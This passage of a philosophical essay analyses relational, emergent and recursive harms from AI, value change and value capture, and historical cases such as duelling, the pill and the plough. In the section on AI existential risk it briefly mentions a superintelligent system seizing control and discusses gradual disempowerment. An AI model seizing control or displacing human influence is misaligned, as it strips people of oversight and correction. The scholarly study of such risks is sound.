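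Granovetter's original article had no empirical test, and the extreme sensitivity to one person depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who erred about 3 per cent of the time on average and could change their minds. They used groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and the amount of variation Granovetter had identified as critical. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With the errors, practically all did. But in groups of ten, the outcome stayed almost as unpredictable as before, and most families and circles of friends are closer to that size.

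A harm can thus be both emergent and predictable. It is emergent because of the gap between what the members of a group are like and what the group ends up doing. Macy and Evtushenko agree with Granovetter that this gap can remain even when people act partly at random.

### Recursive harm

A recursive harm makes more of itself likely by changing the conditions that produced it. The test is whether the harm already done would keep producing more if the original cause stopped. Because Maria confides in her friends less, they might get out of practice at listening. They would then give worse advice, and she would have another reason to prefer the assistant.

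A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let d be the size of the first shift, and suppose that every shift produces a further one g times as large. The total is

d + gd + g²d + … = d/(1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original shift, and if g is 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the change continues until something outside the formula stops it, for instance because nobody is left to change. In one extreme, value lock-in, the feedback keeps people's values where they are and nobody can correct them any longer.

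The total is very sensitive to g when g is high. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from ten times the original shift to twenty, and a researcher would need very good data to tell those two values apart. High feedback also takes longer to take full effect. The first ten shifts make up more than 99 per cent of the total when g is 0.5, but only about 65 per cent when g is 0.9. At 0.9, a researcher who measured only the first shift would find a tenth of the eventual harm.

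The formula holds g constant, but g falls if people notice what is happening and resist, and rises if they lose the alternatives they could have gone back to. Only experiments can show what g is for people and AI systems.

### One property without the others

| Example | Relational | Emergent | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant sends Maria's complaint about her sister to the sister by mistake, and the sister stops trusting her | Yes | No | No |
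| A lake can absorb the waste of 150 households, 200 households use it, and the fish die | No | Yes | No |
| A man who sleeps badly worries about it, and the worry keeps him awake | No | No | Yes |
| Many friends confide less, become worse at listening, and so hear fewer confidences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The misdirected message is also a localised harm, because it is a single event with two identifiable victims. A relational harm can therefore be as easy to trace as a broken leg. The sleepless man is also easy to identify, though it may be hard to say which night his trouble began.

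The midwives feared a decline in tolerance for disability, which would be an emergent harm. It might also be recursive, if people who met fewer disabled children became less willing to raise one, though the midwives' remarks are not evidence that this happens.

### Structural, societal and accumulative harm

Several theories of technological risk describe such harms under other names. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of risks into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act. Their main example is the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The railways worked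 as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Their criterion for a structural risk is that it would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. The lake meets this criterion because adding or removing one household makes no difference to the fish, but Granovetter's group doesn't, because one person's threshold determines whether 100 people adopt the practice or only one does. So structural risk and emergent harm overlap but are not the same.

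A structural cause can also produce an entirely localised harm. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The structure of incentives explains the crash, but the harm was confined to one event and one victim.

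"Structural" therefore describes causes, and most harms have causes of several kinds. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That suggestion can be misleading. In the Uber case, for example, somebody decided to switch off the brake.

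Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguished harms by their victims instead of their causes. If a face recognition system is biased against people of colour, each person it misidentifies suffers an individual harm, and the sum of these is a collective harm. She argued that there is also a societal harm, because everyone, including people the system will never scan, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Tan replied that this leaves the line between collective and societal harm unclear. If every citizen has that interest, the societal harm again looks like a sum of individual harms, spread over more people.

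This reply doesn't defeat Smuha's equality example, because equality is a relation. Nothing in one citizen's file shows whether the state treats her as an equal, so the harm is relational. The harm in Smuha's rule-of-law example is emergent. Officials who rely on AI advice they can't check may make each decision correctly, yet over thousands of cases, nobody is really accountable for the law's application any longer. "Societal harm" is a useful label for lawyers, but it covers both kinds of harm, which need different evidence.

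Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applied similar reasoning to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on the subject usually imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, for example from manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and job losses, would gradually weaken institutions until an otherwise modest shock caused a collapse. Most of these disruptions are harms in their own right, with identifiable victims. The loss of resilience is emergent because it results from the disruptions together, not from any single breach or layoff. The process would also be recursive, because failures in one system would amplify failures in others.

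The biological concept of niche construction gives a more general account of recursion. Organisms alter their surroundings, and the altered surroundings then shape the organisms. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* extends this idea to technology. Navigation systems, for example, get drivers to their destinations but may leave them less able to find their way without help. New technologies also upset settled ways of living and force people to adapt, which takes skills and money that some people lack. The unequal results can then reinforce the inequality in skills and money.

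Niche construction is value-neutral, however. It includes both controlling fire and ruining one's own habitat. Calling a niche harmful requires a standard from outside the theory, such as health, autonomy or success at a particular task, and a niche can do well by one standard and badly by another.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most ambitious of these theories, combines emergence and recursion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. Employers would replace workers, and then managers, with AI. Machine-made material would increasingly drive culture, and governments that relied on AI would need less cooperation from their citizens. Each decision could seem sensible to the people who made it, but institutions would eventually stop serving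 human interests, and people would lack the means to correct them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional, involving many agents and non-linear, with no single agent or defining event behind it. In the pathway it maps, people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Much of the response would have to come after AI had spread, by managing how society uses it and making sure people's needs are met.

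Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though people usually interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička regards leaving out this resistance as a form of technological determinism. In the formula above, resistance lowers g and can make it negative. If g is −0.5, each shift provokes an opposing reaction half its size, and the total is two thirds of the first shift.

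This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that opposition would be strong enough. Jedlička calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic. One of his own examples, a bank that fails because its customers believe it will, shows that people's interpretations can also speed up a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the outcome as inevitable, since they call for regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence.

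The disagreement is about whether resistance would arise while it could still be effective. A defender of the theory could point out that a strike achieves little when employers no longer need the strikers. Jedlička could answer that workers would anticipate this and strike earlier. The theory's conclusion depends on whether the loop that weakens people runs faster than the loop that alarms them.

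### Whether these harms reduce to localised ones

A sceptic could accept every example so far but deny that any of them shows a new kind of harm. On this view, we only need to count individual harms, because a damaged friendship is a loss to Maria and a loss to her friend, a harm to society is many harms to its members, and a recursive harm is one harm after another.

The claim that these harms consist of effects on individuals and the interactions between them is mostly right. Granovetter's model is the best argument for it, because 100 individual thresholds and one rule fully determine the outcome. Ifländer and colleagues maintain that harms at higher levels differ in kind from those below and are not aggregates of them. In one of their examples, a system persistently misreads the emotions of a whole demographic group, so its members receive unsuitable responses and other people form false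 expectations of them. But each of these effects happens to particular people. The example shows that the misreadings interact, which is compatible with reducing the harm to individual effects and their interactions.

The sceptic is wrong, though, to treat the bookkeeping as addition, because the differences individuals make need not sum to the total effect. For each person in Granovetter's original group of 100, the comparative account compares how many people adopted the practice with how many would have done so without that person. Without the person whose threshold is 0, nobody would have adopted it, so that person makes a difference of 100. Without the person whose threshold is 1, only one person would have, so the difference is 99. The last person makes a difference of 1. These differences add up to 5,050, although only 100 people adopted the practice. At the lake, the fish died, but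 they would still have died if any one of the 200 households had been absent, so each household's difference is zero, and so is the sum.

The sceptic can repair the method by comparing what the whole group did with something else it might have done. This gives sensible answers but abandons the assumption that one can assess each act separately and then add up the results. A recursive harm involves a similar choice, between attributing d or the full d/(1 − g) to the first cause, and the facts about individuals don't settle it.

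Relational harm can also be reduced to harm to individuals, as long as one of the parties minds the loss or is worse off for it. If a friendship fades and both people are equally well off and equally content, a sceptic will say there was no harm, but someone who believes in the relational self may disagree. Their dispute is about what is good for people, so analysing the structure of harm will not resolve it.

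Even a complete reduction would do little to help someone find such a harm, hold anyone responsible for it or put it right. Smuha describes three obstacles. People often can't tell that an opaque system has disadvantaged them, let alone prove it. If they can, their own loss may be too small to justify a complaint. They may also have agreed to give away their data in return for some personal benefit, though that data can be used to target somebody else. Maria's friend is in an even worse position, because she has no account with the company and no conversation to complain about.

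Attribution is difficult for a different reason. If every household can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, blaming any one of them seems arbitrary, and a regulator would do better to limit the total. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so miss the cumulative effects of individually lawful AI systems. A harm may therefore consist entirely of effects on individuals even when individuals can do little about it.

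### When a claim of emergence cannot fail

Calling a harm emergent can become an excuse for having no evidence. If no single interaction has to show the harm, a thousand harmless conversations don't count against the claim, and if the harm takes decades, a year without signs of it doesn't count either. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), an unreviewed working paper, argues that AI regulation often displaces, transforms or conceals harm instead of removing it, so systemic risk may grow while compliance improves. This can happen, but the theory becomes impossible to refute if people treat a rise in measured harm as proof of it and a fall as proof that the harm has moved elsewhere.

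Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has a milder version of the problem. It predicts collapse once accumulated disruptions pass a critical threshold, but she leaves its value to other research and suggests that analysts keep updating it. Until someone sets a value, analysts can't use the hypothesis to tell whether a society that keeps absorbing disruptions is resilient or close to collapse.

The remedy is for researchers to say in advance what would count against a claim of harm. For relational harm, they would have to question friends and relatives as well as users, and the claim would fail if those people noticed nothing and the relationships worked as well as before. For emergent harm, they would have to choose a measure for the whole group, such as how often people in a town turn to each other for help, and compare towns where AI assistants are common with similar towns where they are rare. A recursive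 harm should keep growing for a while after its original cause has stopped, so the claim would be weakened if the effect faded as soon as people stopped using the system. Evidence would count against gradual disempowerment if AI spread through workplaces and governments over a long period while wages and citizens' influence over the state held steady. Proponents of that claim would have to say beforehand how long the period must be.

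## When a change of values counts as a harm

A technology that changes what people value also changes the standard they judge it by. They may approve of the change by their new values even though they would have condemned it by their old ones. Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to an interest doesn't settle such cases, because people's interests depend partly on what they value.

Van de Poel and Kudina give the small example of glass office doors, which they say lead people to expect transparency at work, reduce the value of privacy and make employees feel watched from within. They offer no evidence for this, but it is a useful test case. Suppose a company replaces its solid doors with glass ones. Tom, who works there, hates them. He thinks everybody is entitled to some time unobserved, even if they are doing nothing wrong. Five years later he likes the openness, and suspects that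 a colleague who hangs a coat over the glass has something to hide.

Judged by his earlier values, Tom has lost something and now distrusts others for wanting what he once wanted. Judged by his later values, the office has improved and he used to be needlessly secretive. Someone who judges by how the values changed will object if Tom got used to the doors only because he had no choice, whichever attitude is better. Someone who judges by wellbeing will ask what people in the office can still do, such as phone a doctor or talk to a union representative without the manager seeing. They might find little harm to Tom but a good deal to a colleague who is ill.

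We can explain how Tom's attitude changed without knowing which verdict is right. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that two people can agree on how the contraceptive pill altered sexual morality while one welcomes the result and the other deplores it. He says any such change can be judged as progress, regress, neutral, or uncertain. People may be uncertain because a new technology can create situations that nobody has enough experience to judge.

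### Earlier values

Judging a change by people's earlier values is attractive because it stops anyone from making the change acceptable just by getting people to accept it. If Tom's present satisfaction could justify what his employer imposed, any imposition would be justified once it had lasted long enough to seem normal.

The strongest counterexample to judging a change by a person's earlier values is the loss of a prejudice. Nigel Pleasants would have to regret losing his racist and homophobic attitudes if he judged the change by the values he held as a boy, but almost everyone would say he is better for having lost them.

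It can also be unclear what someone's earlier values require. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. Giang expects that spending more time with his friend Gail would have this effect. If it does, his earlier taste for seriousness counts against the change, but his earlier wish to value seriousness less counts in favour. Philosophers call such a wish a second-order desire, and some identify people's real values with these desires. That view doesn't solve the problem of prejudice, because, as van de Poel notes, second-order desires can be unethical too. For example, a bigot may wish he had fewer doubts.

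Earlier values can also lapse. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest and decided to study particle physics. It would be odd to say she harms herself if she now turns down a place in a band.

### Later values

People who have been through a change know what it is like, which is a reason to trust their judgment of it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

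One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire. Someone who hasn't accepted doesn't know what it is like, and everyone who has accepted recommends it, but perhaps only because it changed them. Paul concluded that people can't make such a choice rationally by imagining how they would feel, but that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A common reply is that they can use other people's experience to estimate how likely each reaction is, without imagining the reactions themselves. Paul's argument is a reason to doubt Tom's early certainty that he would always hate the glass doors, but it doesn't show that his present contentment is reliable.

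In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster explained one way contentment can mislead. People may stop wanting what they can't get without being aware of the process, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference and contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

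Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances, are the strongest objection to judging a change by people's later values. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity. If the programme had never come, someone who asked only whether the women approved of their lives would have found nothing wrong.

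Later approval can mislead even when nobody is deprived. Pettigrew imagines Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will disappear if she waits three months. If she conceives now, though, she will probably come to love that child too much to wish she had had another one instead. Her gladness would be sincere, but it is no reason to conceive now. Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel, has the opposite problem, because she would regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would regret the book, while if she doesn't write it she will keep her present standards and regret not having written it.

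Observers can also mistake public approval for private approval. Van de Poel uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of pluralistic ignorance, in which the members of a group all follow a norm they privately reject, because each thinks the others believe in it. Surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso found low support for female genital cutting even though the practice was widespread. Similarly, Tom and his colleagues might all praise the glass doors in public but privately miss the solid ones.

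### Averaging earlier and later values

Pettigrew proposes a compromise that treats a person's past, present and future selves like group members who disagree, and combines their values in a weighted average. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* gives the reasoning. My decisions affect my future selves, so I should take their values into account. I may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put me where I am.

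Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become either a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she expects that it would make her value conformity more, and that it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conservation work scores 7 out of 10 and leaves her values as they are. Police work scores 3 by her present values and 8 by the values it would give her. If w is the weight of her present values, police work has an overall score of

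3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

This average is more than 7 only if w is less than 0.2, so Aneri should join the police only if her present values carry less than a fifth of the total weight. The answer depends on the weights, which averaging doesn't determine. Averaging also assumes that an 8 means the same for the later Aneri as for the present one, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem.

Pettigrew's theory is about rational choice, so it is less suited to judging harm. Tom, for instance, didn't choose the doors. Also, if later values count whatever their source, a company could raise its product's score by making its future customers more enthusiastic. To prevent this, the weights would have to depend on how the later values came about.

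### How the change came about

Under a process standard, a change of values is a harm if it bypassed the person's own judgment, whatever the result. The fox's change counts as a harm because the grapes haven't changed and he has learned nothing about them. Elster suggested that adaptive preferences, unlike learned ones, reverse when the old options return. If Tom tried a solid door again for a month and wanted to keep it, his liking for glass was probably resignation. If he still preferred glass, he had more likely learned something.

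Philosophers disagree about whether a change in someone's values is bad just because the person didn't notice it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, argue that conversations with AI systems can change people's values without their knowledge and so alienate them from their identity. They worry especially about people outside Western cultures, because language models tend to reflect American values. Aboodi replied that such shifts are a problem only if they result from manipulation, and that concern about authenticity is specific to Western cultures.

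Pleasants's history supports Aboodi's first point. He lost his prejudices without noticing and seems no worse off, which makes his case the strongest counterexample to any standard that requires awareness. But a standard that objects only to manipulation is too permissive, since nobody manipulated the fox. Aboodi's second point is weaker, because even if the ideal of authenticity is Western, people elsewhere may have their own reasons to object to their children growing up with American values.

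Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that personalised AI advisors reason together with their users to prevent "value hijacking". Such an advisor would involve users in each decision and confront them with discrepancies between the values they state, the values they aspire to and what they do. This would make it rarer for people's values to change without their noticing, but people can deliberate carefully and still adopt values that suit them badly.

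### Wellbeing and capabilities

Nussbaum judged people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Her list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health, play, relationships with others and control over one's environment. By this standard, the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off whether or not they minded. Because the list covers what people are able to do, it allows for choice. A monk who fasts isn't deprived in the way a starving person is, since he could eat.

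A harder case is someone who knowingly and permanently gives up a capability. A monk who takes an irrevocable vow of poverty can no longer own property, so he has lost some control over his environment. If he understood the vow and never regrets it, he hardly seems a victim. A defender of the list of capabilities could say that he is harmed but has accepted the harm. But then knowing that a change is harmful would not be enough to decide whether to object to it.

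The list also depends on who writes it. Van de Poel remarks that philosophers who regard values as objective avoid relativism but have trouble explaining how anyone comes to know them. An earlier generation might have put a wife's obedience on its list. Nussbaum sensibly kept hers open to revision, but the people who revise it will have values that technology has helped shape. Her list includes protection from unwarranted searches, for example, but not being unobserved at work. Years behind glass doors might affect someone's opinion on whether it should.

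### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends, a couple who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

He defines value capture by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or expressed as a number. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they don't adapt it to fit themselves. People who use a step count as a rough guide to health, and stop following it when their knees start to hurt, still control their own values.

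Value capture can leave people's stated values unchanged. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth but judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, and a survey of the academic's values would not detect it.

His main evidence is *Engines of Anxiety*, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, which often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most applicants in the online discussions Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to assume the aim was to get into the "best" school. Schools that pursued goals the rankings didn't measure, such as serving poor local communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most of these schools eventually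 gave up their original missions.

Nguyen concedes that incentives can explain what the schools did without any change in their administrators' values. The applicants are better evidence of a change in values, but employers look at rankings too, and an online discussion may not show whether someone wants prestige or the job that comes with it. The Human Development Index, in which the United Nations ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case because its creators attached no rewards to it. They also warned that it was a gross simplification, yet governments became intensely concerned with their rankings.

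Nguyen argues that value capture harms people when the value they take on fits them poorly. Consenting at the start doesn't remove this harm, even for the many people who buy a Fitbit hoping that it will take hold of them in this way. Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy, because even the most autonomous people get many of their values from others. His argument draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people try out specific goals and learn from experiences such as boredom or absorption whether those goals suit them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. Someone captured by the scale would have stayed miserable, but Nguyen began to look for elegant climbs and concentrate on moving with control, and he came home from climbing trips restored.

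Institutional measures are especially likely to fit badly, even when nobody has bad motives, because they have to work for everyone. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. Land in England was once measured in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, so only local people could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, which is useful to a distant official but is little help in judging whether a family can live on it. Step counts are likewise comparable across millions of people because they ignore what each person wants from exercise.

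People have adapted privacy, as a value, to their surroundings. Nguyen cites the writer Jane Jacobs, who observed that people in dense cities avoid eye contact and stay out of others' conversations because constant friendliness would overwhelm them. In a village, the same reserve might seem cold. This suggests asking whether openness suits the work Tom and his colleagues do, rather than whether more privacy is always better.

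Nguyen's argument holds only to the extent that people's lives go better when they tailor their values to themselves. He supports this claim mostly with examples, several from his own life. People can also develop values that suit them badly without an institution's influence, and a crude target may at least get them to leave the house. He accepts that the benefits of value capture sometimes outweigh its drawbacks, and that precise shared targets make sense for vaccination or carbon emissions. He sees much less reason for everyone to share one standard of fitness or music.

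Monti describes the effect of language models on a community of speakers as value capture. This stretches Nguyen's definition, which requires an explicit statement of a value, because a chatbot's habits of speech may influence its users without stating one.

### Moral progress

Some changes in values that technology helped bring about are widely judged to be good. Van de Poel cites research that credits children's use of laptops in Ethiopia with a shift towards gender equality. If existing values were always presumed better than new ones, this shift would count as a harm until somebody proved otherwise.

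The best argument for giving existing values the benefit of the doubt is that they reflect long experience. But earlier technologies and powerful people shaped those values too, and the people they disadvantaged often had little say. Some might also argue for caution because a new value may be hard to undo or because a company may profit from it. Those are good reasons to make sure that people can correct a change if it turns out badly. They don't show that the old values were right, and they count equally against making the old values permanent.

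The pragmatist view is that values should be able to change because people meet new problems. Van de Poel and Kudina imagine Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She first thinks that justice means equal shares, but concludes that three slices for her and one for Bob would be fair because she needs more. If many people reached similar conclusions in other cases, their society might come to see justice as distribution according to need. That society would be less just by the old standard, but it might deal better with hunger. Van de Poel and Kudina add that Jane would do well to ask Bob before deciding.

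But their account treats an inquiry as successful when unease ends, and unease can end either because people have solved a problem or because, like the fox, they have resigned themselves to it. Van de Poel suggests a better test. If values are beliefs about what is good, a change of values is justified when new information or experience justifies the change of belief. Tom would have reasons to change his mind if he had found that passers-by rarely look in and that colleagues now ask each other for help more often. If he has only stopped noticing the glass, he has no new reason. The test is still hard to apply, because people who have merely got used to something may sincerely say they have learned from it.

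### Five questions about a change of values

An investigator can often make progress without first deciding which values are correct. The following questions don't define harm. One bad answer proves little, but several make the case for harm much stronger.

1. **Did people notice the change?** Tom noticed the doors but perhaps not the shift in his own opinion, which his old emails might reveal. An unnoticed change can be for the better, but nobody will try to correct it if it isn't.

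2. **Could they have refused it?** The cost of refusing matters as much as the formal right. Tom could have resigned, which is not much of an option if he needed the job. Someone who tires of a Fitbit can take it off.

3. **Can they reverse it?** This applies to both the circumstances and the values. The company could put the solid doors back, but if no one remembers wanting them, no one will ask. A trial period with the old arrangement would show whether people still have a use for it.

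4. **Who gains from it?** A company can profit from a change that is good for its customers, so profit alone is no proof of harm. It is a reason to check the company's assurances. Queloz objected to Lang's proposal that somebody could use personalised AI advisors to manipulate people who have less power. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that his design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. That leaves open who would make a company honour it when manipulation pays.

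5. **Would they endorse it if they knew how it came about?** Suppose that Tom learns that the company chose glass so that managers could see who was at their desks. If this makes him angry, his approval depended on not knowing. If he doesn't mind, that counts in favour of the change, but he is still judging by the values that the doors may have given him. It would help to ask people who left when the doors were new, and people who still work behind solid ones.

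## Evidence from earlier technologies

Older technologies have been around long enough for any effect on people's values to appear. Historians can follow a moral change from beginning to end, and social scientists can compare people who had a technology with similar people who didn't.

### Pistols, pills and pork

In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) examine the role of technology in four radical changes in the morals of whole societies. They call such a change a technomoral revolution if technology played a "noteworthy role" in it, even if there were other causes.

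The first episode is the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. Gentlemen had long fought with swords, which few people outside the aristocracy owned or knew how to use, but they switched to pistols during the eighteenth century. Early pistols were so inaccurate that duellists often missed, and new customs, such as standing further apart and agreeing on a fixed number of shots, also kept deaths down. Somebody usually had to fetch the pistols, which gave the duellists time to calm down.

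Hopster and colleagues argue that pistols allowed businessmen and tradesmen to fight duels too, and that duelling then stopped being a way to show one was a gentleman. They take the second claim from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who held that duelling lost its connection with honour partly because the middle class took it up. The historian Robert Shoemaker, their main source on weapons, rejects this explanation. In his London records, the vast majority of duellists were still gentlemen at the end of the eighteenth century, although the share of other men had grown. He thinks instead that people came to expect gentlemen to be gentler, and that courts and newspapers offered better ways to defend a reputation.

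The second episode is the change in Western sexual morality since the 1960s. The number of people using contraception worldwide rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million by the mid-1990s. The share of Americans who said that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s. Hopster and colleagues credit the pill with separating sex from reproduction, which weakened the argument that homosexual acts are wrong because they can't produce children.

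But values also shaped the technology. The birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped fund the research behind the pill because they already wanted women to have this freedom. Scholars also describe a sexual revolution in the 1920s, decades before the pill, though they credit it partly to other contraceptives.

The third episode, which concerns the treatment of animals, is unfinished. Nearly a third of Americans told pollsters in 2015 that animals should have the same rights as people, yet Europe and North America have produced and eaten more and more meat since the 1960s. Technology has helped both the meat industry and its critics. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and industrial farms hide the animals from the public, while activists use cameras to show how the animals live. Hopster and colleagues predict that good substitutes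 would make people more willing to give up meat, and perhaps more willing to recognize that animals suffer. But people might switch to substitutes without any change in their values.

The fourth episode, the plough, rests on research by economists and needs a closer look. Hopster and colleagues draw five patterns from the four episodes. Technologies change what people can do, as pistols did for tradesmen, and what they must give up to make a choice, as meat substitutes might. They can destabilise a norm by bringing new people into a practice. People on either side of a moral dispute can use technology to advance their cause, as the activists did with cameras. A technology can also create a "technomoral niche", an environment in which some norms survive more easily than others. Danaher and Sætra's list of mechanisms already covers the first two patterns. The idea of a niche adds a reason why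 a moral change might last.

### Ploughs and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped beliefs about women. Ploughing takes strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. In societies that used the plough, men therefore did more of the farming and women worked in the home. Boserup suggested that people in these societies eventually came to believe that women belonged in the home.

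Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this belief had lasted after the farming ended. They matched a database of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation to 7,612 present-day languages and a map of the world's population. From this they estimated the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared countries, adjusting for present income and for the ancestors' climate, livestock, settlements and political organisation.

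Alesina and colleagues estimate that women's participation in the labour force is about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in one where nobody's did. Average participation across countries was 51 per cent. The estimate stayed between about 9 and 15 points when they also adjusted for factors such as religion, war, oil and communism. Ancestral plough use accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in participation between countries, and they warn against concluding that only history matters.

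This correlation could also have arisen because societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used differences in how much crops benefit from ploughing. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more than sorghum and millet, because farmers have to prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. Soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, whatever people think about women. The suitability of the ancestors' land can therefore serve as what economists call an instrument, something that influences the suspected cause and has no other connection with the outcome. With this method, the estimated effect on women's participation rose to about 22 points.

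The published figures give some reason to doubt that the crops have no other connection with women's work. Having ancestral land that was fully suited to wheat, barley and rye raised the predicted share of plough users by 0.74 and lowered women's participation today by 10.6 points. If the plough was the only link, its effect was therefore

−10.6 / 0.74 ≈ −14 points

Land suited to sorghum and millet raised the predicted share of plough users by only 0.12, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Such land should therefore have lowered women's participation by at most one or two points, but it was associated with participation about 19 points higher. Alesina and colleagues concede that the method's central assumption "cannot be taken for granted". Their results held when they adjusted for slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall, but this doesn't explain the 19-point difference.

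A comparison of immigrants' daughters in the United States avoids some of these problems. These women all grew up under American laws and looked for work in the same kind of economy, so differences between them are more likely to come from beliefs they learned at home. Among about 57,000 women, those whose fathers came from countries with a full history of ploughing were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those whose fathers came from countries with none. Among married women whose parents both came from the same country, the gap was about 14 percentage points. This comparison is the study's best evidence that beliefs themselves have lasted. But people who emigrate aren't typical of their countries, and immigrants who live close together may keep their home country's customs as well as its beliefs.

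Comparisons within countries gave mixed results. In surveys, people in districts with a history of ploughing were about 10 points more likely to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, but women there were about as likely to work as women elsewhere. Alesina and colleagues blame imprecise data, because the surveys recorded where people lived but not their ethnic group. In censuses from eight countries that did record ethnicity, women from plough-using groups were on average 4 points less likely to be in the labour force, though there was no clear effect in Mongolia or the Philippines. The Mongolian result arguably fits the theory, since people there lived mainly from their animals and the plough mattered little, but Alesina and colleagues have no explanation for the Philippines.

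### Television in India and Brazil

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses interviews with the same people in rural India over three years, before and after cable television reached some of their villages. It compares how people changed in villages that got cable with how they changed in villages that did not, because villages with cable may have been richer or more liberal to begin with.

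Suppose, with invented numbers, that women in villages that get cable name 3 situations in which a husband may beat his wife, and a year later name 2. In villages that don't get cable the number falls from 3 to 2.8. The effect attributed to cable is the difference between the two changes:

(2 − 3) − (2.8 − 3) = −0.8

This is correct only if both groups of villages would have changed at the same rate without cable. Jensen and Oster argue that they would have, because before cable arrived, attitudes in the villages that got it were not moving in a different direction from attitudes in the others.

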